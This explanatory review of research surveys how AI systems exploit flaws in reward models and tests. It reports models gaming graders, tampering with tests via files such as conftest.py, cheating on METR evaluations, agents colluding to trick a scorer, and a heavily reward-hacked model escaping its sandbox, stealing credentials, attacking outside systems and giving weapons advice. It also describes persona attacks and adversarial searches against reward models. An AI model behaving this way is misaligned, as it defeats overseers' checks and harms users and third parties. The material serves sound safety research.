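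Singh then tested the agents on 30 stories unrelated to the game. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. The agent chose among four actions, each rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The average rating runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the attacks, Singh added text to the agent's standing instructions telling it to adopt a persona that rejected ordinary morality. The five personas included a hard-headed pragmatist, an eminent expert and a scheming character from fiction. The table gives the results for the 27-billion-parameter model.

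| Training | Score without attack | Average rise under attack | Score with fictional persona | ETHICS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.162 | 0.265 | 78.0% |
| Game payoffs only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.275 | 77.5% |
| Payoffs and moral actions | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.131 | 66.5% |
| Payoffs and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 66.5% |

Moral training removed about four fifths of the damage but lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 11.5 percentage points. A developer who chose among these agents only by their answers to ordinary moral questions would have picked one of those that the personas corrupted most easily.

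The fictional persona still worked on the trained agents, raising their scores to nearly four times the normal level. Moral training gave the 9-billion-parameter model no protection against the persona. The larger model therefore gained more from the training, so scale may help, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In a larger experiment, with 205 stories and five repetitions, Singh inserted personas into a quarter of the training episodes. The average rise under attack was 0.030 for agents trained with rewards for moral reasoning, compared with 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.168 for agents trained with random rewards. Exposure to the personas in training was therefore not enough to protect the agents. Agents trained with an unnamed fictional schemer resisted that persona almost completely, but two famous characters absent from their training still raised their scores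 to 0.151 and 0.167, so the defence carried over only partly to new versions of the same attack.

These scores rest on one research group's ratings, and Singh acknowledges that nobody compared the language model's grades for the reasoning with human moral judgements. It is also unclear whether the personas expose errors of judgement, because an agent playing a villain may be accurately predicting what a villain would do. The result matters most for a value model if an optimiser can insert similar text into what the model reads, for example by writing a reply that tells the model what role to play.

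### Reworded inputs

RewardBench is a widely used test of reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good reply and a bad reply, and the model passes if it gives the good reply the higher score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these items in 28 ways that should not change the correct ranking, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or surrounding everything with quotation marks. It tested ten leading reward models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

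In RewardBench's maths items, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A model that rewards the box as well as the mathematics is easy to exploit, because anyone can put a wrong answer in a box.

Some of the harsher alterations pushed accuracy below 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in large and small models. Wu and colleagues also found that the most accurate of the seven conventional reward models was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations, so a developer can't rely on the original benchmark to pick the best model.

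They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty whenever it gave a reply and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the standard way.

| Type of item | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
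| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and coding | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped even with alterations that were very unlike paraphrases, which supports the optimists' hope that robustness can generalise. It lowered accuracy on the original items by about 2 to 6 points. On the safety items, which are the closest to moral judgement, the new model lost less accuracy than the old one when the wording changed, but it was still less accurate on both the original and the altered versions. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

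None of these alterations was designed to defeat a particular model. Wu and colleagues expect that attacks tailored to one would do more damage.

### Searching for the highest score

Researchers can search every possible answer when answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 words, word fragments, symbols and pieces of computer code.

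The highest-scoring tokens were often sensible. A model with 2 billion parameters ranked "love" highest, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and one with 3 billion ranked "freedom" highest. An optimiser that searched every one-token answer would therefore have given a reasonable one under either model, which is direct evidence that an exhaustive search doesn't always end in an absurd answer.

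More worryingly, the bottom of the rankings included ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", alongside slurs, words for violence and scraps of code. Christian and colleagues think the words for minority groups scored low probably because they appear in the training data mostly in replies that annotators rejected. Underrating a word isn't an exploitable error in the sense used here, but a system that optimised the scores might learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all.

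Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people. They used about 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that shows two things, such as a bike lane and sliced bread, and asks which ranks higher. Across some 7,500 items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a model and the visitors was 0.29. Ignoring ties, they put about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. Two models agreed with each other on about 78 per cent of pairs. The visitors ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average.

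Some of this disagreement isn't error. The visitors saw pictures, they weren't a representative sample, and people who doubt that there is an exact V can fairly say that "the greatest thing ever" has no right answer. But one model ranked "Sports bra" first on the list. It is hard to think of a reasonable interpretation of human values that would put it there, so this is an error even by Steiner's standard.

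With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 17 million billion possible three-token answers, too many to score one by one. Christian and colleagues therefore used a method that repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradient to choose swaps likely to raise the score. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token, "LOVE", had scored 4.6. The search found that the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the model predicts that people would prefer this answer to "LOVE" more than 99 per cent of the time. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, the search found a string of enthusiastic but ungrammatical phrases about authentic love that scored 9.7.

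In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated the search for bad replies by training a language model with 8 billion parameters to attack a target reward model. The attacker's reward was highest when the target scored its reply above the average for ordinary replies and a second reward model, used as a rough guide to quality, scored it very low. An attack on a real reward model succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's reply to an ordinary one while independent judges (people and two large language models) preferred the ordinary one.

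The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. The overrated replies included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle. Turner had doubted that developers would build a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence. Here an attacker about a fortieth of the grader's size succeeded, though it had a second reward model to guide it. The result also supports Yudkowsky's claim that search can lead a system to choose options that its value model wrongly rates highly. It gives little support to his claim that human values are fragile, because a reply without punctuation is bad writing rather than a moral disaster. The success rate also doesn't measure how common extreme errors are, which matters most on the view that the damage depends on the tails of the error distribution.

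Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's replies to the training data as examples of bad replies, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked, but a different attack might still succeed.

A model's failure under attack also doesn't show that an ordinary system trained on its scores would find the same input. In another experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a large reward model to stand in for V, and counted an attack as successful only if the target scored a reply above average while the stand-in scored it far below average. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. For comparison, the researchers trained a language model in the ordinary way to raise the same target's score, and continued for three times as long as was best for its performance. That model produced such replies on only about 1 per cent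 of the prompts.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Some errors in a value model come from how it infers values from human choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this inference requires assumptions, and that wrong assumptions can lead to wrong values.

Suppose a woman can eat a cake, which is worth 1 to her, or go for a walk, whose later health benefits are worth 3. When choosing, she gives later benefits only a fifth of their weight, so the walk feels worth 0.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she chooses the cake about 60 per cent of the time. A value model that treats her choices as noisy but unbiased will infer that the cake is worth 0.4 more than the walk, when it is really worth 2 less. Observing more of her choices would only make the model more confident that the cake is better.

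A model that accounted for her impatience could recover the right answer. Given that the cake was worth 1 and that she gave later benefits a fifth of their weight, it would value the walk at 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. With an incorrect weight of a quarter, it would value the walk at 2.4, which is too low but still more than the cake's value.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this problem with simulated people who had biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and aversion to losses. Treating a biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than learning nothing from her choices. Getting the type of bias right but its strength slightly wrong was better than ignoring the bias. When the bias was known, most kinds, at some strength, revealed more about a person's values than perfectly rational behaviour did. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the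 same way whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed makes the mistake of starting to overtake, which reveals her preference.

A value model can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she effectively can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot interprets a person's feedback as the worst possible feedback for her true values, so it moves towards the opposite of what she wants.

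Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the assumption about human choice has to be. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, for any assumption and any set of observed choices, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the assumption as one likes but whose inferred values would be badly wrong. The proof changes this person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to V, this shows that a failure is possible but not that it is likely.

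Their second theorem rules out such contrived people. It requires, roughly, that as an option becomes more valuable to someone, an action that has started to lose its appeal never becomes attractive again. If θ is the list of numbers that describes her values and θ̂ is the model's estimate of it, then

average ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between her real and assumed behaviour

Here c reflects how much her choices reveal about her values. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so as we steadily improved our understanding of human choice, we would also get steadily better at learning human values. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and with data from real people, but they also describe a simple navigation problem that doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

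The second theorem supports the optimists, but it limits only the error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a small difference between the learned and true values can lead to much worse performance, so they couldn't guarantee how well a system optimising the learned values would perform.

In her talk, Dragan applied the same idea to training with human feedback. In her example, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, so the reward model learns to reward what the system did. Dragan recommended that a system stay uncertain about what people want, because something that is good in small amounts may be bad in large amounts. She warned that this wouldn't help with systematically biased feedback,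 which leads to wrong conclusions however carefully the system weighs it.

Dragan said she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't know to spare a house of cards. Language models have this knowledge, so she now worries that developers can't reliably get it into the score that a system optimises. Her example of the reversed answer about fake happiness shows a problem with Barnett's idea of simply asking the model, because the answer can depend on how the question is worded.

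### Accidental quirks or alien features

Biased choices can't explain every error, because image classifiers also have adversarial inputs, and people make few mistakes about whether a picture shows a bird. An adversarial picture typically differs from the original by tiny changes to many pixels, which people don't notice but completely change the classifier's answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on LessWrong, reviews two explanations of these errors.

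On one account, these errors are accidental quirks that arise because training finds a function that fits the examples but behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. The essay describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no mistakes on 10 million test points, but its boundary between the spheres was wrong in most directions, so it would have mislabelled some points on each sphere.

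On the other account, the classifier has learned real patterns that people don't use. Adversarial pictures often fool several different networks in the same way, which would be unlikely if the errors came from each network's own quirks. Researchers also altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, for example mistaking a bird for a bicycle, and then trained a new network only on these pictures, with the mistakes as labels. The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real signs of bicycles that people can't see.

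If the errors in value models are quirks, separately trained models will make different ones, and comparing the models should expose many of them. Bukharin and colleagues found some support for this. On ordinary replies, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), but on the attacker's replies it was strongly correlated with lower quality (−0.70). However, the attacker was rewarded for making the two models disagree, so it was unlikely to find an error that both shared. Christian and colleagues found that reward models agree with each other more than with people, and that a reward model inherits some of its preferences from the language model it was built from. Both findings suggest that models share some errors, which a comparison between them would miss.

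The essay also recounts a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected that networks would still contain "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would more likely work if the networks were large enough and had enough data. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view. To fool one adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, for instance, an attacker has to make changes that mean something to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. In other experiments, small alterations designed to fool adversarially trained networks also changed which animal people saw when they glanced at the picture.

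One commenter replied that adversarial training treats the symptoms and would be hard to apply to human values. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a bird still shows a bird, so they always know the right label. They have no such rule for which changes to a plan for the world leave its value the same. They could ask people to judge each new plan, but that would be slow, and the experiments with animal pictures suggest that people have adversarial inputs too, as Dai suspected.

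## Evidence on whether optimisers find and use these errors

Researchers built those attackers to expose mistakes. An ordinary optimiser is designed only to raise the score, and it may reach good outputs without encountering the mistakes. In Bukharin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training rarely produced the extreme errors that the attacker found on every prompt. Other researchers have optimised for longer or with more capable systems, and measured how the true value changed as the score rose.

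### Over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of replies to everyday instructions. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on its choices. The gold model's score stood in for V, and each smaller model was a proxy, U, for that score. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

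As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gold score's gain over the starting system fitted a simple formula for each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several, so a good fit to the data used to choose them would be weak evidence for them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

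The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Replies sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| about 150 | 4 | 1.20 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 0.80 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these constants, sampling is almost self-limiting, because a developer would have to draw 24 million replies to every prompt to lose a third of the benefit. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By their formula, the gain returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. A developer who trained for about 2.7 times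 as many steps as it took to reach the peak would therefore lose the whole gain, if the formula holds that far. However, reinforcement learning's gold score peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails on inputs unlike its training data. In their illustration, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra words stop helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

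As the proxy's size increased, β fell smoothly and the best attainable gold score rose. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more data above that. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. These results support the optimists' view that errors shrink as value models improve.

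Yudkowsky's prediction that stronger optimisers do more damage had less support. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its replies were better to begin with. However, Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they thought neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems that were.

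Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of periodically retraining the reward model on fresh feedback. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add βd ln k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round has lost all its gains, two rounds would still give nearly twice the highest gain a single round can reach. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test it. Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about repeated rounds, because the reward model and the system it trains may settle on shared blind spots.

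### Later versions of the experiment

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods over-optimise too. Instead of a gold score, they used GPT-4's judgements of which of two answers was better. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse, so verbosity can't have been the only flaw that training exploited.

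Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion. They wanted to know how much the best attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. Their theory says that the average gain can be no more than

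σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given reply would suit a new prompt. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they give the system no information about any others (the theory assumes that one reply's value reveals nothing about another's). The best it can do is to pick the best of those 2M that suit the prompt, and the best of m normally distributed values is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average.

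The maximum gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If every reply suited every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow up to 5.2. Doubling the 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons.

The experimental results followed the predicted shape. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, but it fitted the larger proxies significantly worse than the curve in √(ln M). The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the gold model's choices. More feedback therefore raises the limit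 on useful optimisation, but each further gain requires far more comparisons than the last.

The theory does not explain why the gold score should ever fall. Its proof defines the proxy as the average true value of a reply given all the comparisons, and for that proxy the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score however hard the optimiser searches. Smith and Winkler's correction gives the same guarantee when the prior is right. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from the ways a trained reward model falls short of that ideal, and later work by their colleagues does not estimate how large those shortfalls are for moral questions.

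None of these experiments measured human values. The gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to apply to people. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences either, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled replies instead of training a system.

### Training on people's approval

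Gao and colleagues describe errors by human judges as a second source of over-optimisation, which their design leaves out because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Their example is a robot hand from 2017 that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it was grasping it. A reward model that matched the judges perfectly would also have given this behaviour a high score, so more comparisons from the same judges could not have corrected the error.

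A made-up case shows how the same thing could happen with written answers. Suppose a language model answers 60 per cent of difficult questions correctly, and judges approve 95 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 69 per cent. If training then teaches it to argue so well that judges approve 60 per cent of its wrong answers, approval rises to 81 per cent, although it gets no more questions right. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

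Training can favour persuasion over accuracy whenever persuasion is easier to learn. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and neat formatting as examples of features that reliably win approval, so systems learn to overuse them. When developers reward only a correct final answer, a system can also learn to guess the answer and invent the reasoning.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Developers often train a language model to write code by running automatic tests on the code and rewarding the model when the tests pass. U is then the number of tests passed, and V is whether the code does what the user needed. A model hacks the reward when it raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, it may write a file called conftest.py, which Python's testing software loads automatically and which can change the reported results.

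In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this habit can spread. Their design, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, had three steps:

1. They told a model about several possible hacks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, in which the hacks worked.
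3. They tested it in situations that had nothing to do with those tasks.

The models that had learned to hack also misbehaved in the unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. When the researchers described the hacks in the instructions and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When the models had only read about the hacks in about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

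The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The misalignment score is the average rate of bad behaviour across six tests, one of which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. The table shows the four runs in which models learned to hack from the documents. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and run | Misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
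|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

One test accounts for much of each misalignment score, and some of the misbehaviour had causes other than hacking. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. The smaller Olmo model also misbehaved slightly more after the same training with the hacks disabled. In an experiment that combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model hacked its tests, but its misalignment score fell.

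Other studies give mixed evidence on whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misbehaviour rose when models began to hack and stayed low in runs where they never learned to. If the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about the same as models that didn't. The researchers also trained a model on invented documents to instil the belief that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that a model which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone sometimes discovered new hacks in new settings, but became no worse in other respects.

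These studies all found that ordinary training finds exploitable errors in tests and reinforces their use, at least when the errors are easy to reach. Their results differ on whether a broader change of character follows. The model doesn't seem to need to reason about its tests for this training to work. Golechha and colleagues saw runs in which the model made an honest attempt at the problem in its written reasoning, then submitted a hack. That fits Turner's account, in which reward shapes habits, including those the grader wrongly rewards.

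### More capable systems

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. They took a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models and trained it at large scale on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They then tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations.

In some of these, the model had to solve a cybersecurity exercise. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get the answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded this. The version from before the hackable training never made an unauthorised attack.

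Where no grader was apparent, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. They add that its problems would be very hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests. Their result may reconcile some of the conflicting findings on smaller models, since a system can do extreme things to raise its score without becoming generally malicious. But the team chose the environments because they were hackable, so we can't tell from the experiment how often normal training produces such a system.

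Hacker-Opus comes close to what Turner meant by a grader-optimiser. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms a picture of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim. OpenAI reports that several companies' most advanced models have, at some stage of training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted without any special prompting. In 2022 Gao and colleagues could assume that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. That assumption no longer looks safe, so their curves may be a poor guide to current systems.

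Agents also exploit tests that were not used to train them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On this set-up, METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The time-horizon estimate depends heavily on how these attempts are counted.

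| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities. They are more useful as a measure of the gap between U and V. Judging the model only by whether the tests passed gives a time horizon about 24 times as long as counting every attempt to cheat as a failure. METR cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

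The same pattern has appeared outside a controlled evaluation. After OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt reports that the agents had worked together for days on ways to trick an evaluation's scorer.

Developers can find and repair some of these flaws. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reports an improvement that it tentatively credits to better training environments. It also says that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches open cheating would probably catch worse misbehaviour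 too. METR would be more worried by a future model that cheated much less, because it might only have learned to avoid detection.

### From tests to moral judgement

Most of this evidence concerns code, and a flawed test of code is in some ways easier to exploit than a flawed value model. A coding agent can often read the surrounding files, run experiments and see at once whether a trick has worked, and it may even be able to edit the test. A system whose replies are scored by a value model usually has none of these advantages. It can exploit an error only if training happens to produce an overrated reply and then reinforces it. This may be why ordinary training so rarely reached the extreme errors in Bukharin and colleagues' experiment.

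Reward hacking is easier to detect in code than in moral matters. A programmer who reads a rigged test can usually see that it is rigged, and METR could tell honest successes from dishonest ones well enough to report both. If a value model overrated a subtly manipulative plan, the people checking the plan might make the same mistake. Reward hacking could then look rare in moral matters because nobody recognised it.

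Gao and colleagues' experiments are closer to the moral case in one respect, since their proxies were learned models of preference. The damage they measured was mild. Over-optimisation made replies worse than the best ones, mostly by undoing earlier improvements. This is nothing like the ruined futures in Yudkowsky's essays, but a chatbot that answers everyday instructions has little opportunity to cause harm on that scale.

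Hacker-Opus's advice on biological weapons is the clearest case here of an optimiser doing something nearly everyone would condemn in order to satisfy a grader. The advice doesn't suggest that the model could no longer tell right from wrong, because it behaved well when no grader was in view. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people approve of and caring about it describes this case better than any error in the model's moral knowledge. This suggests that a system trained hard enough on a value model's flawed scores may act on a wrong score even when it could have given the right answer if asked.

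A direct test would optimise a system against a model of moral judgement, then ask people to rate the highest-scoring results, with plenty of time and information. A gold model would be a poor substitute for those people. Christian and colleagues found that reward models agree with one another more than with people, so the gold model and the proxy would probably overrate some of the same things. If the optimiser found one of those shared errors, both scores would rise and the error would look like an improvement.

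## Whether limiting optimisation keeps its benefits and avoids the harm

A developer with an imperfect value model may still use it safely by optimising it less or by correcting it along the way. Moderate selection can do a lot of good. In Gans's example with three replies, choosing the best of four drafts improved the result, but choosing the best of a hundred made it much worse. The example specifies V, so we can see where to stop. A real developer has to set the limit without seeing V, and a limit strict enough to be safe may also remove most of the benefit.

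### Choosing from the top fraction

An agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't penalise one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses this example to introduce Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. A quantiliser needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades that human investors make. It ranks these actions by the utility function U and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with common actions more likely to be picked than rare ones.

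This limits the harm even if U is badly wrong. If ordinary behaviour includes an action with probability P, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most P/q. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does (which is never below zero) and adding up the results gives

average harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm under ordinary behaviour

Suppose ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is, so its risk of disaster is at most one in ten thousand, even if disasters get the highest U. No other method that keeps to this limit gets a higher average U. The highest average comes from making actions 100 times as likely, starting with the top-scoring ones, until their probabilities add up to 1, which happens after exactly the top 1 per cent.

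Gans's three replies show the trade-off. Reply C has the highest U but the lowest V. It makes up 2 per cent of ordinary outputs.

| q | Chance of returning C | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

At its best, the quantiliser does slightly better than best-of-n sampling, which never gets above 0.84. But if q is below about 0.06, the result is worse than with no selection. The bound limits how much more harm the agent does than ordinary behaviour would, but it doesn't ensure that the optimisation is worthwhile.

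It also depends on knowing that ordinary behaviour is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below one in a million, developers would need about 3 million examples without a disaster. An action must also be as harmless when the AI system takes it as it was when the people who supplied the examples took it. A trade that does no damage when one investor makes it could do serious damage if a million copies of a system made it on the same day.

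The cap also applies to good outcomes. If ordinary researchers would find a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in 10 million. The design is therefore useful mainly for tasks that people already sometimes do well.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. If each ordinary choice has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a disaster, the risk over 10,000 independent choices is about 1 per cent, but the upper bound on the quantiliser's risk rises to 63 per cent. Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with an ordinary probability of one in a thousand, ordinary behaviour produces the sequence once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser that selects separately at each step can raise each probability to one in ten, so the sequence may occur once in a thousand attempts,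 a million times as often.

Developers could instead apply the quantiliser to whole plans, which restores the original factor of 100. They would then need a distribution of ordinary plans, and the agent would have much less freedom. To keep the overall factor at 100 over a ten-step plan, an agent choosing step by step could narrow its choices only to the top 63 per cent of actions each time.

### How much pressure to apply

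Even a proxy that contains almost no information about V can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this and call it "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent begins by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about V or the environment. Like the optimiser in the railway example, it then reweights each policy by e^(λU), where U is the policy's average score and λ is the optimisation pressure. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies may truly be better than others.

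The proof uses the proxy U = ηV + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is random. When λ is tiny, a policy's probability rises or falls in proportion to how far its U score is above or below the average. The noise raises the probability of good and bad policies equally often, so its effects on V cancel out on average, while the ηV term consistently makes good policies more likely. As λ increases from zero, average V therefore begins to rise at a rate of η times the variance of V among the starting policies.

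For any other proxy, the same calculation gives the covariance between U and V among the starting policies. A little optimisation therefore helps whenever this covariance is positive, which developers can test by asking people to rate ordinary outputs from these policies.

The theorem gives the direction in which V first moves, but not where V peaks or how high the peak is, so developers can't use it to decide how much optimisation to apply. The earlier model with familiar and unfamiliar actions shows how little warning a developer might get before V falls. A quantiliser in that model achieves an average V of 1.5 with q = 0.1, 1.9 with q = 0.01 and −0.4 with q = 0.001, while average U rises throughout.

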